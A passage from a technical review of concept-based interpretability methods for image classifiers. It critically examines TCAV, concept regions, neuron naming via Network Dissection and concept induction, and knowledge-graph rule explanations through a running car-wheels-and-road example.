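Some concepts may have no direction. Suppose a layer puts cars at (1, 0), bicycles at (0, 1), boats at (0, 0) and horses at (1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but no line separates the classes with wheels, cars and bicycles, from boats and horses. Both pairs also have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between the averages is zero.

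Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the direction with a region. A point in activation space belongs to the wheel region if it is closer, on average, to the images with wheels than to those without. In practice, they train a classifier with a curved boundary to mark out the region. Their score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside it.

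In their tests, the regions recognised concepts in new images more accurately than the vectors did, especially in later layers. They also computed how well each score correlated with the share of each class's examples that people had marked as having the concept:

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird photographs | 0.86 | 0.52 |

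Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. This is true of the association in the data, but it is little evidence of what the classifier uses, since a perfect wheel detector would score 1.00 on this comparison without any access to the classifier. TCAV measures sensitivity, which needn't match how common a concept is. A classifier like A from the first section, which encodes wheels but ignores them, would have a TCAR score close to 1 for wheels because nearly all cars have them.

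### Encoded but not used

Unlike probe accuracy, TCAV can detect a case like classifier A. If one activation tracks wheels perfectly and the score for "car" depends only on another, the wheel vector is (1, 0), the gradient is (0, 1) and the directional derivative is zero. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, also uses interventions to test whether a model uses information, separately from whether it encodes it.

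A probe sometimes succeeds only because the activations still contain information from the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer and recovered patients' cancer grades from its activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. They conclude that the network had learned the grading system on its own. But doctors compute the grade from two numbers, the Gleason scores, and the network received both as inputs, so a network that merely passed them along might have given a similar result.

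Activations can also contain information left over from earlier training. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, probed a network that tells individual gorillas apart. The probe could read a gorilla's sex from the activations about as well before the network had learned this task as afterwards, so its success couldn't show that the network used sex to tell gorillas apart.

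To test whether the network uses the "sex" direction, they added multiples of it to the activations, ran the remaining layers and checked which other gorilla was the closest match. This often changed the match to a gorilla of the opposite sex. They discounted cases where the final activations were unusually far from those of any real image, since a large enough change in any direction might disrupt the output. This test gives stronger evidence than a derivative because the change is large enough to alter the match.

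The measured sensitivity still depends on what the direction represents. For one picture of a mother nursing an infant, a heatmap showed that the infant had contributed to the probe's answer of "female". Moving activations along the probe's direction might therefore add some "infant" as well as "female".

### Wheels and road in one direction

The same thing can happen with wheels in the worked example. Suppose the first activation responds to wheels and the second to road surface, and the "wheel" vector is (0.6, 0.8) because the pictures with wheels also showed more road. A classifier that relies only on the road has a gradient of (0, 1), so the derivative along the "wheel" vector is 0.8 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1.

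Suppose we replace the negative images with pictures of cars on roads with their wheels out of view, whose activations average (2, 6). The difference becomes (3, 0), the vector becomes (1, 0) and the TCAV score falls to 0, even though the classifier and the wheel pictures haven't changed.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show that probe accuracy reveals little about this problem. They trained probes for 148 concepts on a ResNet-50, then collected images that each probe wrongly identified as containing its concept. They used these images as the positive examples for a second probe, so none of its training images contained the concept. The second probes still detected the concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing.

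The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is expected, because the first probe was used to select the second one's training images. But the 74% still shows that a probe can appear to work without any example of what it is supposed to detect. For the concept "car", images generated to match the original vector contained road and vegetation.

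Nicolson and colleagues tested the effect on TCAV with Elements, a collection of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. When colours and shapes were independent, only stripes and triangles had high scores for the class "striped triangles" across several layers. When only triangles could be red, red also had a high score. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so the researchers thought it was unlikely to be using red.

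That inference is weaker than it sounds, because every red shape in those images was a triangle. Perfect accuracy suggests that the network didn't need red, but it could still have learned red as extra evidence for a triangle. Testing the network on red striped squares would distinguish sensitivity to red from a mixed-up vector.

They also examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random negative images, probes for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that doctors had marked as lacking the concept raised the accuracy to 60–75%. But the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar to each other. The TCAV scores still looked sensible, because they agreed across layers for many concepts and the irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues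 concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores, so the explanations were plausible but lacked good evidence that they were faithful.

There are several remedies:

- **Choose competing negatives.** Kim and colleagues train some vectors to separate one concept from related ones instead of from random images. For wheels, the negatives could be pictures of roads.
- **Subtract the unwanted direction.** If u is the direction for road, the corrected vector is v − (u · v)u. In the example, u = (0, 1), so the result is (0.6, 0), which contains only the wheel activation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for cars with the vector trained on mistakes, and road and vegetation became much less prominent. The method can only remove cues that someone has identified or captured in a vector.
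- **Train on outlines.** They also trained probes to match the outline of the object instead of giving one answer per image. For "car", these responded to shiny metal, while the ordinary probes responded to wheels and road. This reduces the influence of the background but also changes which features of the car the vector represents.
- **Compare the vectors.** A high similarity between the "wheel" and "road" vectors is a warning that their scores can't be interpreted separately.

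### Layers that disagree, and wheels at the bottom

A TCAV score is computed at one layer, and the result may differ at another. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers with a score that is 1 when a concept's influence has the same sign in every layer and 0 when the layers split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a selection of concepts and classes on ImageNet. But 23% of these scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, which means at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

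Layers can disagree even when the probes are accurate. In a ResNet-50, the probes for stripes were over 96% accurate in every layer tested, but stripes seemed to favour "tiger" and "leopard" only in a late layer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that moving towards "dog" raised the predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time in the layer they chose, but had no clear effect in several late layers. The layers may represent different aspects of a concept, so the disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. Reporting only the layer with the highest score would exaggerate the evidence.

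A probe can also give the same feature different weights in different parts of the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right. For a network that recognises "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vector had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand vector's score was often no different from random. This difference was correct because position was part of the class.

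With cars, position is more likely to mislead. In side-on photographs the wheels are near the bottom, next to the road, so a "wheel" vector may partly mean "something dark near the bottom". Vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect they were detecting whether sky was visible. Plotting the vector's strength at each position can reveal such patterns. Summing each feature map over all positions before training forces the probe to give a feature the same weight everywhere. Probes trained this way were much less prone to the corner effect.

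### Windows above wheels in GoogLeNet

The imagined analyst in *ConceptExplainer*, who found windows and car sides ranked above wheels, was using TCAV scores. The system gets its concepts by running ACE on 50 images of each class, then averages the scores of 20 vectors per concept, all from one layer of GoogLeNet. Urban backgrounds were also among the influential concepts for vehicles, but not for jeeps, and the jeeps the analyst found were all photographed in deserts and woods.

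This example illustrates how to use the tool. It is not a controlled finding that GoogLeNet relies on windows more than wheels, and nobody tested that by removing the wheels or windows. The ranking reflects how consistently a concept raises the score, not by how much, and it could change in another layer. The analyst also named the concepts by looking at the segments, and a segment showing a wheel may include some road.

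### A graph of what the layers encode

Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, use probes to compare a network with its data. Their tool, BAGEL, computes two numbers for each class and concept:

p_data(wheel | car) = car images with wheels / all car images

p_model(wheel | car) = average probability of "wheel" from a layer's probe, over all car images

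CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplies concept labels for images that have none. BAGEL draws the results as a knowledge graph that links classes to concepts. With the default threshold of 0.5, a link is green if the numbers for the data and the model both reach the threshold, blue if only the data's does, and red if only the model's does.

For a ResNet-50 that distinguishes red foxes from kit foxes, most links in one layer were green, but "grassland" and "white underside" had blue links, and "brown" and "forest" had red ones. For a DenseNet121 that distinguishes huskies from wolves, "forest", "mountain" and "wood" had red links. Chorna and colleagues suggest that the networks may overemphasise the animals' surroundings.

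The graph can't establish that, because both numbers measure a concept's presence. If a probe were perfect, p_model would equal p_data for every concept, including those the classifier ignores. Differences between the two therefore come from the probe's errors, some of which the training method could cause. Chorna and colleagues weight the examples so that images with a concept count as much in total as images without it. If a forest appears in 10% of images and a layer carries no information about forests, a probe trained this way will output about 0.5 for every image. The average is then at the threshold, and the link could turn red because the layer doesn't encode forests.

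They also tested whether BAGEL recovers the five concepts most strongly associated with a class in the data. Averaged over the best layer of each of eight networks, one version of BAGEL found 88% of these concepts for huskies and wolves, and TCAV found 60%. TCAV did better than that version on cats and dogs (90% against 80%) and on foxes (100% against 60%). Another version of BAGEL found 100% for foxes but only 35% for cats and dogs.

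This comparison favours methods that report what is common in the data, but TCAV could be correct in omitting a common concept if the classifier doesn't use it. Chorna and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a concept doesn't confirm that the network uses it, and that biases in the data may not affect the network. A red link to "forest" is best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervention, such as painting out the trees behind the wolves and checking whether the label changes.

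## Naming individual neurons with knowledge-graph concepts

A concept activation vector combines all the activations in a layer into one direction. Another approach looks for the concept that makes each individual unit respond. A unit, or neuron, is one filter with its feature map in a convolutional layer, or a single number in the layers near the output. If a unit responded only to wheels, we could switch it off and see what happens to the score for "car".

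### Overlap with labelled regions

The standard way of naming units comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It needs images in which people have outlined the objects and their parts, so they assembled the Broden collection. For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Run the network on every image and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
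2. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold.
3. Compare this region with the outlines of each concept, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU).
4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

The measure divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in either, with both counts summed over the images:

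IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

M_k is the region where unit k is above its threshold, and L_c is the region that people labelled as concept c. Here is an invented example for a collection with 12 million pixels, of which the unit's region covers 60,000:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 90,000 | 12,000 | 138,000 | 0.087 |
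| Road | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 1,030,000 | 0.029 |

The unit gets the name "wheel", although half of its region lies on roads and only a fifth on wheels. Road scores badly because it covers so much of the collection. Even if the unit's whole region lay on roads, the IoU for road would be only 0.06.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 cut-off doesn't change how networks rank. That supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't make the name of any particular unit more reliable. They also showed people the image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human-written names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 37% and 82% in the first. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already agreed with a human description.

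Some units seem to match parts of objects. Bau and colleagues mention one, in an earlier object classifier, that detects bicycle wheels. But a unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts, and the method keeps only the best match. It also can't name a unit after a concept that isn't in Broden.

### Searching two million classes for a description

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) avoid the slow work of outlining objects by using only a list of the objects in each image. Their method, concept induction, searches a hierarchy of classes for a description that fits the images that strongly activate a neuron but not those that barely activate it. Sarker and colleagues built the hierarchy, which has about two million classes, from Wikipedia's categories.

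They tested a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs from ADE20k into ten types of scene, such as kitchen, street and highway, with 86% accuracy. They examined a layer of 64 neurons near the output. For neuron 1, the steps were:

1. Find the neuron's highest activation over 1,370 images, which was 10.90.
2. Take the images that reach at least 80% of this value (8.72) as positive examples, and those that reach at most 20% (2.18) as negative examples.
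3. Link each object listed for an image to the Wikipedia class with the same name.
4. Run a reasoning program, ECII, to find the description with the best coverage.

Coverage is the share of examples that a description E sorts correctly:

coverage(E) = (positives that fit E + negatives that don't fit E) / (all positives and negatives)

The best description for neuron 1 was "cross walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

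High coverage is weak evidence that a description is good, because strong activations are rare and the negatives greatly outnumber the positives. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a description that fits 8 of the positives and 5 of the negatives has a coverage of 0.993, but one that fits no image still gets 0.990. All the neurons' descriptions had a coverage above 0.96, including some very poor ones. Neuron 58 was named "plank, casserole" with a coverage of 0.998, but the neuron responded to only 3 of 80 new pictures that matched the name.

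### What a confirmed name means

Those new pictures came from a second stage, which is the more useful test. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each name and ran the results through the network. They counted a name as confirmed if at least 80% of the matching pictures activated the neuron. For "cross walk", 165 of 186 pictures did. Of the 50 neurons that responded at all, 20 had their names confirmed. In a further batch, 19 of these 20 responded significantly more strongly to matching pictures than to others.

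The paper says a picture activates a neuron if it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, but its percentages can't be based on that threshold. For neuron 1, 91% of matching pictures in the further batch supposedly reached the threshold of 8.72, yet their median activation was 4.13. The results fit a much weaker criterion of any activation above zero. For pictures that don't match the name, the median activation is zero for exactly the seven neurons that fewer than half of those pictures reportedly activate. A confirmed name therefore probably means only that the neuron responds at least slightly to most pictures of the thing.

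Many of these neurons also respond to pictures of other things. Four of them have names related to roads:

| Neuron | Name | Matching pictures that activate it | Other pictures that activate it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross walk | 88.7% | 28.9% | 3.1 |
| 43 | central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 1.1 |
| 48 | road | 100% | 73.9% | 1.4 |
| 51 | road, car | 98.8% | 48.6% | 2.0 |

The ratio is the factor by which the odds of a match increase when the neuron is active. For neuron 48 it is only 1.4, so its activity is weak evidence of whether a picture matches "road". The ratio somewhat understates how well the neuron detects roads, because some of the other pictures came from searches such as "central reservation" and also show roads.

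Neuron 51's description requires both a road and a car, so we can't tell from the result whether the neuron responds to cars, to roads or only to the combination. This is the same problem as in the previous section, where wheels and road shared one direction.

### Three names for the same neuron

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan et al., 2024) compares concept induction with two other ways of naming the same neurons. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each image, then picks the word whose scores most closely follow the neuron's activation. The other method uses GPT-4 to identify what distinguishes the positive images from the negative ones, given lists of the objects in each set.

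Concept induction named neuron 51 "road, car", GPT-4 named it "Street Scene" and CLIP-Dissect "bedroom". The name "bedroom" is wrong, because only 4.5% of bedroom pictures activated the neuron.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed name | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Neurons that also passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different names that passed, as reported | 19 | 5 | 12 |
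| Different names that passed, counted from the detailed results | 18 | 5 | 14 |

The last two rows differ because some names repeat. Concept induction used "skyscraper" for two neurons, so the 19 names that passed include only 18 different ones. Two of GPT-4's names failed for one neuron each but passed for others, so all 14 of its names should count as passing.

Concept induction produced the most varied names, and Dalal and colleagues conclude that it performed best, but GPT-4 named more neurons. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones might well do better.

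GPT-4's names have a different weakness. Five of the 14 are classes the network was trained to recognise, such as "kitchen" and "bathroom", and saying that a neuron detects kitchens hardly explains why the network labels an image "kitchen". Concept induction named neuron 30 "teapot, saucepan", which would be more informative, but the name fits less well. The neuron responded to 81% of the pictures matching that name and 48% of the others, compared with 91% and 42% for GPT-4's name, "Kitchen". The more specific name may therefore give a false impression of how the network recognises kitchens.

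### Edges and textures in plant classifiers

All these names come from lists of objects, but a neuron might respond to a texture or an edge. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (November 2026) used visual properties instead. Earlier work had shown that classifiers of plants, weeds and crop diseases could often beat chance when given only a 20-by-20-pixel patch, usually of background. Dalal and colleagues looked for the properties of these patches that activate the neurons.

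The researchers measured properties of each patch, such as edge strength and texture coarseness. They divided the range of each measurement into intervals and stored the results in a knowledge graph. A concept-induction program then searched for intervals that distinguished the patches that strongly activated a neuron. A description passed if held-out patches that fitted it activated the neuron significantly more, with at least a medium-sized difference.

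The experiments covered five datasets, five patch positions, four types of network and three depths. Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements, 48,013 produced a testable description, and 13,164 of those passed the test. That is 27.4% of the tested combinations, or 12.5% of all combinations.

The average pass rate fell from 40% in the middle layers to 12% in the deepest ones. Edge measurements had the highest rate, 64.5%, but the researchers tested them only in the middle layers, where pass rates were generally higher. They had asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which measurements suited which layers. They tested Tamura features, a family of texture measurements, at all three depths, and the pass rate fell from 55% to 34%, so depth seems to matter even when the measurements stay the same.

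The study also compared these rates with how well the networks classified the patches:

| Dataset | Accuracy on patches | Chance | Neuron–feature pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 91.1% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 70.2% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 33.6% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 16.9% | 9.1% | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 1.7% | 1.0% | 28.0% |

The number of neurons with a valid description has no clear relationship to accuracy on patches. The networks for sugarcane had the most such neurons but did only moderately better than chance on patches. So we can't use the number of neurons we can describe to judge how much a classifier depends on the background. Accuracy on patches isn't a direct measure of that either, since a network that can classify from the background alone may not use it when the plant is visible.

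Dalal and colleagues favoured neurons whose activation correlated with the network's confidence, but they say that their results don't establish which features influence its decisions. They propose changing the features to find out.

### The core concepts of a bedroom

In *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) use ConceptNet to judge whether a network has learned the concepts a scene should contain. A scene's core concepts are those that ConceptNet links to the scene and that people have labelled in images of it. For a bedroom, they include bed, lamp and nightstand. A stricter version keeps only concepts that are common in images of the scene, with a cut-off chosen so that no two scenes have the same list.

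The method measures the overlap between units and labelled objects in one image, then compares the resulting concepts with each scene's core list. In one example, a network labelled a bedroom "utility room". Its units had detected the armchair, floor and wall, but not the bed. In 79% of errors, the units' concepts covered more of the wrong scene's broader list than of the right scene's. This is consistent with the idea that the network misclassifies scenes because it misses some of their concepts. But a bedroom that looks like a utility room probably contains similar objects, so the pattern could arise even if the network used other features.

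The paper reports two large gains, of "over 23%" and "over 26%", and they measure different things.

The 23% gain comes from merging concepts with similar meanings, such as "armchair" and "chair". Guan and colleagues group the concepts by their positions in a numerical representation of ConceptNet, then remeasure the overlap between units and concepts. The gain is a relative increase in IoU, although they call it a "point gain" in the abstract, so an IoU of 0.050 would rise to about 0.062. The increase ranged from 17% to 26%, depending on the representation and the number of groups. Merging also enlarges the labelled regions, which could raise the overlap even if the merged concepts had little to do with each other. Comparing the result with random merges would show how much ConceptNet contributes.

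The 26% gain is in accuracy on ADE20k, which rose from 52.96% to 67.11%, an increase of 14 percentage points, or 26.7% of the original accuracy. It comes from a second classifier trained on the network's activations and on scores for how well the units' concepts match each scene's core list. The original network does not become more accurate. Computing the scores requires human-drawn outlines of the objects in each image, so the second classifier seems to receive information that the network never had. On another dataset, Opensurfaces, accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points.

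### A valid proof that may not be the reason

Instead of naming neurons one at a time, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, read concepts from many neurons together and use logic to connect them to the label. They trained three networks on drawings of trains, each to recognise one type of train, and wrote an ontology that defines the types. Its rules include these:

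- A wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car.
- A train with a passenger car and a reinforced car (one with double walls) is a war train.
- Every war train is a type A train.

Each concept has its own small "mapping network", trained to detect it from the main network's activations. A mapping network is a probe that can have several layers, so it isn't limited to concepts that lie along a single direction. If the mapping networks detect a passenger car and a reinforced car in an image of a train, a reasoning program can prove that the train is type A. The justification is a minimal set of rules that, together with these detections, is enough to prove this.

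The readings reflect something about the main networks. de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried to detect 11 concepts in each main network, training the mapping networks on 800 images per concept. They could usually detect the concepts that mattered for that network's type of train. In none of the three networks could they detect open-roofed wagons, which no type depends on, so the mapping networks weren't simply recovering everything in the picture. But they could also detect long trains in the type C network. Being a long train isn't part of the definition of type C, though most type C trains in the dataset were long.

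A valid proof shows that the label follows from the rules and the detected concepts, but the network may have reached the label some other way. Suppose an ontology includes the rule that any vehicle with four wheels and a windscreen is a car, and a classifier labels an image "car" whenever it detects a road. If the classifier's activations still carry information about wheels and windscreens, the mapping networks will detect those concepts and the program will produce a valid proof that the object is a car, even though the classifier based its label on the road.

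de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite discuss this question themselves. They compare it to explaining something in geometry with either Cartesian or polar coordinates. Neither explanation may match how a person understood it internally, but both are meaningful and plausible, which they say is often enough. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this defends the explanation as plausible, not as faithful. It isn't enough for someone who needs to know what the classifier will do when a car's wheels are hidden.

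Relations between named units raise the same difficulty. Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo named the units of a ResNet-152 with Network Dissection, then looked up relations between the names in a common-sense knowledge graph. They counted a relation as probably learned if the units for both concepts were among the ten most active on images showing that relation. Of the candidate relations for whole classes, only 8% passed on a dataset of human actions and 2% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Passing is also weak evidence, because a "wheel" unit and a "car" unit would both be active on most photographs of cars even if nothing in the network represented the wheel as part of the car.

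### From "fires for wheels" to "uses wheels"

A unit's name doesn't show whether the unit affects the label. Even a unit that responded to every wheel and nothing else might have no effect, as in classifier A from the first section. If the unit feeds directly into the class scores, we can tell whether it has an effect by comparing its weights for "car" and for the alternative.

Real neurons also do not always match concepts one to one. In the scene classifier, concept induction gave five neurons names that involve buildings or skyscrapers, so switching off one of them might change little. A single neuron can also respond to several things. Neuron 1, the "cross walk" neuron, had another high-scoring description, "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993, and 48% of the pictures matching that description activated the neuron.

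Here is an invented example with three units, showing how much each adds to the score for "car" in one photograph:

| Unit | Name | Points due to wheels | Points due to road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wheel | 1 | 3 |
| B | wheel | 2 | 0 |
| C | none | 2 | 0 |

Switching off unit A lowers the score by 4, but only 1 of those 4 points comes from wheels. Removing the wheels from the photograph would lower the score by 5, so comparing the two drops would wrongly suggest that unit A accounts for most of the effect of wheels.

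Testing groups of neurons would help, but 64 neurons can form 2⁶⁴ groups, far too many to test. Dalal's 2024 doctoral proposal, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, suggests combining only neurons with related names. This would group units A and B but miss unit C.

A classifier could depend on wheels without having any single unit that responds to them. Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 units from an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, which suggests that the original units match concepts better than random mixtures do. Yet the next layer can reverse the rotation, so the rotated network can give exactly the same output as the original for every image.

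Guan and colleagues switched units off by setting their activations to zero. They scored each unit by the number of its concepts that were on the scene's core list, minus the number that weren't. Switching off the highest-scoring units lowered accuracy, while switching off 20 low-scoring units raised it by about 1.3%. They conclude that core concepts help identify the units that matter.

This result is weaker than it sounds because switching off random units could have changed accuracy in the same directions. As the researchers describe it, they switched off high-scoring units for images that the network had labelled correctly, so accuracy could not rise. They switched off low-scoring units for images that it had labelled incorrectly, so accuracy could not fall. The stricter of the two kinds of core list had larger effects, but they don't describe a comparison with random units.

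A test for wheels could set every unit named "wheel" to its average activation on cars whose wheels are out of view, then do the same with equally active units chosen at random. This would be safer than setting activations to zero, which may create a pattern that the network never normally produces. If the score for "car" fell much more for the "wheel" units than for the random ones, the classifier would depend on those units. If it depends on them for information about wheels, the fall should also largely disappear in photographs where the wheels are hidden. If it doesn't, the units are contributing information about something else, such as the road.

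## Deriving rules and counterfactuals from annotated images

Someone who can't see a classifier's activations can still run it on a collection of images, sort the images by the label it assigns, and look for what the images with each label have in common. This requires a description of every image, such as "contains a wheel, a window and a road". A knowledge graph supplies the vocabulary and adds general facts, such as that a wolf is a wild animal. This method doesn't edit any pixels, so the classifier only processes ordinary photographs. However, several patterns may fit the same images equally well.

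### Ten descriptions of a warehouse

In *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) tried this on six photographs from ADE20k. They linked the annotated objects to the SUMO ontology.

| Photograph | Objects listed |
|---|---|
| Outdoor warehouse 1 | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| Outdoor warehouse 2 | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
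| Outdoor warehouse 3 | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| Indoor warehouse 1 | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| Indoor warehouse 2 | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| Indoor warehouse 3 | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

A program called DL-Learner then searched for descriptions that fit all the outdoor photographs and none of the indoor ones, much as concept induction later did for neurons. All ten descriptions it returned fit perfectly. They include "contains a road", "contains a window", "contains no floor" and "contains no ceiling". Some use terms that aren't in the annotations, such as "contains a land area", which follows from "contains a road" because roads are land areas in SUMO.

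A classifier that checked only for ceilings would sort these six photographs the same way as one that checked only for roads, so the search can't distinguish between them. Sarker and colleagues used ADE20k's own labels in place of a trained classifier's output, so the experiment demonstrates the search but doesn't explain a network.

Their other trials show how much the result depends on the images and annotations. "Contains a body of water" separated mountains from warehouses and workrooms because all four mountain photographs happened to show a river or a lake. The presence of people separated markets from warehouses and workrooms, but only because the annotations left out a man driving a forklift in one warehouse.

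### What a correct rule guarantees

Giorgos Stamou's group at the National Technical University of Athens developed a version with a formal guarantee. Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*, call the collection of described images an explanation dataset. A rule for the label "bedroom" might look like this:

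contains(x, y), Bed(y), contains(x, z), Lamp(z) → Bedroom(x)

In words, every image that shows a bed and a lamp gets the label "bedroom". To check the rule, a program treats the left-hand side as a database query and collects every image whose description satisfies it. The rule is correct if and only if

images matching the query ⊆ images that the classifier labels "bedroom"

The program also uses the facts in the graph, so an image described as showing a wolf matches a query for wild animals if the graph states that wolves are wild animals. One rule about wild animals can therefore replace separate rules for wolves, giraffes and zebras.

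A rule that matches a single image is correct as long as that image has the right label, so correctness alone doesn't make a rule useful. The researchers also compute its recall:

recall = matching images labelled "bedroom" / all images labelled "bedroom"

If the classifier labels 40 images "bedroom" and 30 of them show a bed and a lamp, the recall is 0.75.

The guarantee covers only the images in the explanation dataset, so a new photograph of a bed and a lamp could get the label "hotel room" without contradicting the rule. The guarantee also doesn't cover why the classifier gives a label. Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, acknowledge that they can't know whether the classifier uses the concepts in the descriptions. Both papers call a rule's conditions sufficient for the label, but in a weaker sense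 than the first section's, because nobody has tested the classifier with the rest of the image removed.

### When wheels and roads always appear together

Suppose an explanation dataset consists of these five images:

| Image | Wheel | Road | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | car |
| 2 | yes | yes | car |
| 3 | yes | yes | car |
| 4 | no | no | boat |
| 5 | no | no | boat |

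The rules "every image with a wheel gets the label 'car'" and "every image with a road gets the label 'car'" are both correct, each with a recall of 1. The classifier might depend on wheels, roads, both, or something that nobody annotated, such as the sky.

When several rules match the same images, the full algorithm of Dervakos and colleagues merges them into the most specific one. For example, it would merge a rule about wheels and a rule about roads into "every image with a wheel and a road". To save time, the algorithm can instead keep an arbitrary one of the rules, but the user might then see only the wheel rule and not learn that the road rule matches the same images.

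Liartis and colleagues warn of this problem with a medical example. If every recording of a patient with a sore throat is short, no rule can show whether a cough classifier responds to the sore throat or to the recording's length.

More images help if they show one of the two concepts without the other. Suppose we add an image of a car on a beach, which has wheels but no road. If the classifier labels it "boat", the wheel rule is no longer correct. If it labels it "car", both rules remain correct, but the recall of the road rule falls to 0.75. However, the image also contains sand and sea, and either could have affected the label.

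Choosing such images carefully can matter more than having many of them. In a test with known class definitions, Dervakos and colleagues recovered all three definitions with 600 or more images. They also recovered them with 43 images by including ones that had similar descriptions but belonged to different classes.

Real photographs make this separation harder. One of their rules for an ImageNet classifier was that it labels every image with a surfboard as an aquatic animal. They suspect the classifier is responding to the sea. Another rule linked ears, noses and plants to wild animals, and they traced it to annotators who had listed body parts in some images but not in others. Similarly, if annotators mention wheels only in close-ups, a rule about wheels may describe how the classifier treats close-ups.

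### A needless condition and a pair of odd deserts

A correct rule can also include conditions that make no difference, because adding a condition to a correct rule never makes it incorrect. Liartis and colleagues give an example from CLEVR-Hans3, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Every picture in class 1 contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training pictures but has a random colour in the test pictures. They trained a ResNet34 and searched for rules that described its labels on 2,250 test pictures, 125 of which it had assigned to class 1. They then removed conditions from the best correct rule:

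| Conditions | Matching pictures labelled class 1 | Matching pictures labelled otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Large grey cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 0 |
| Large grey cube, large cylinder | 93 | 0 |
| Large cube of any colour, large cylinder, large metal object | 108 | 547 |

The metal object was unnecessary, and the rule covers more of the class without it, but the colour was essential. This is fairly strong evidence that the network relies on grey, because the cube's colour is random in the test pictures and so shouldn't correlate with anything else. In ordinary photographs, an object's colour may correlate with other features.

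Rules can still reveal problems with a classifier. The same researchers examined a ResNet50 trained to recognise scenes, using 273 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed annotations of objects and their relations. The classifier had labelled each photograph either "desert sand" or "desert road". Of the photographs showing an animal, 72% had the label "desert road", and one correct rule for that label involved giraffes. Of the photographs showing both a road and a man-made device such as a vehicle, 92% had the label "desert sand".

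Liartis and colleagues suspect that some training images were mislabeled. A mismatch between the network's output numbers and the list of class names would also produce this pattern, and would explain why the network seemed to confuse these two classes more than any others. Either way, the rules revealed the problem without access to the network's activations.

### From forest to bedroom

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the image to get another label. If a rule guarantees a label, any change that leads to a different label must break at least one of the rule's conditions. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, prove that rule-based and counterfactual explanations are dual to each other and use counterfactuals to compute rules faster. Their motivating case is loan applications, where it is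 easy to change an entry and run the model again, but changing an object in a photograph is much harder.

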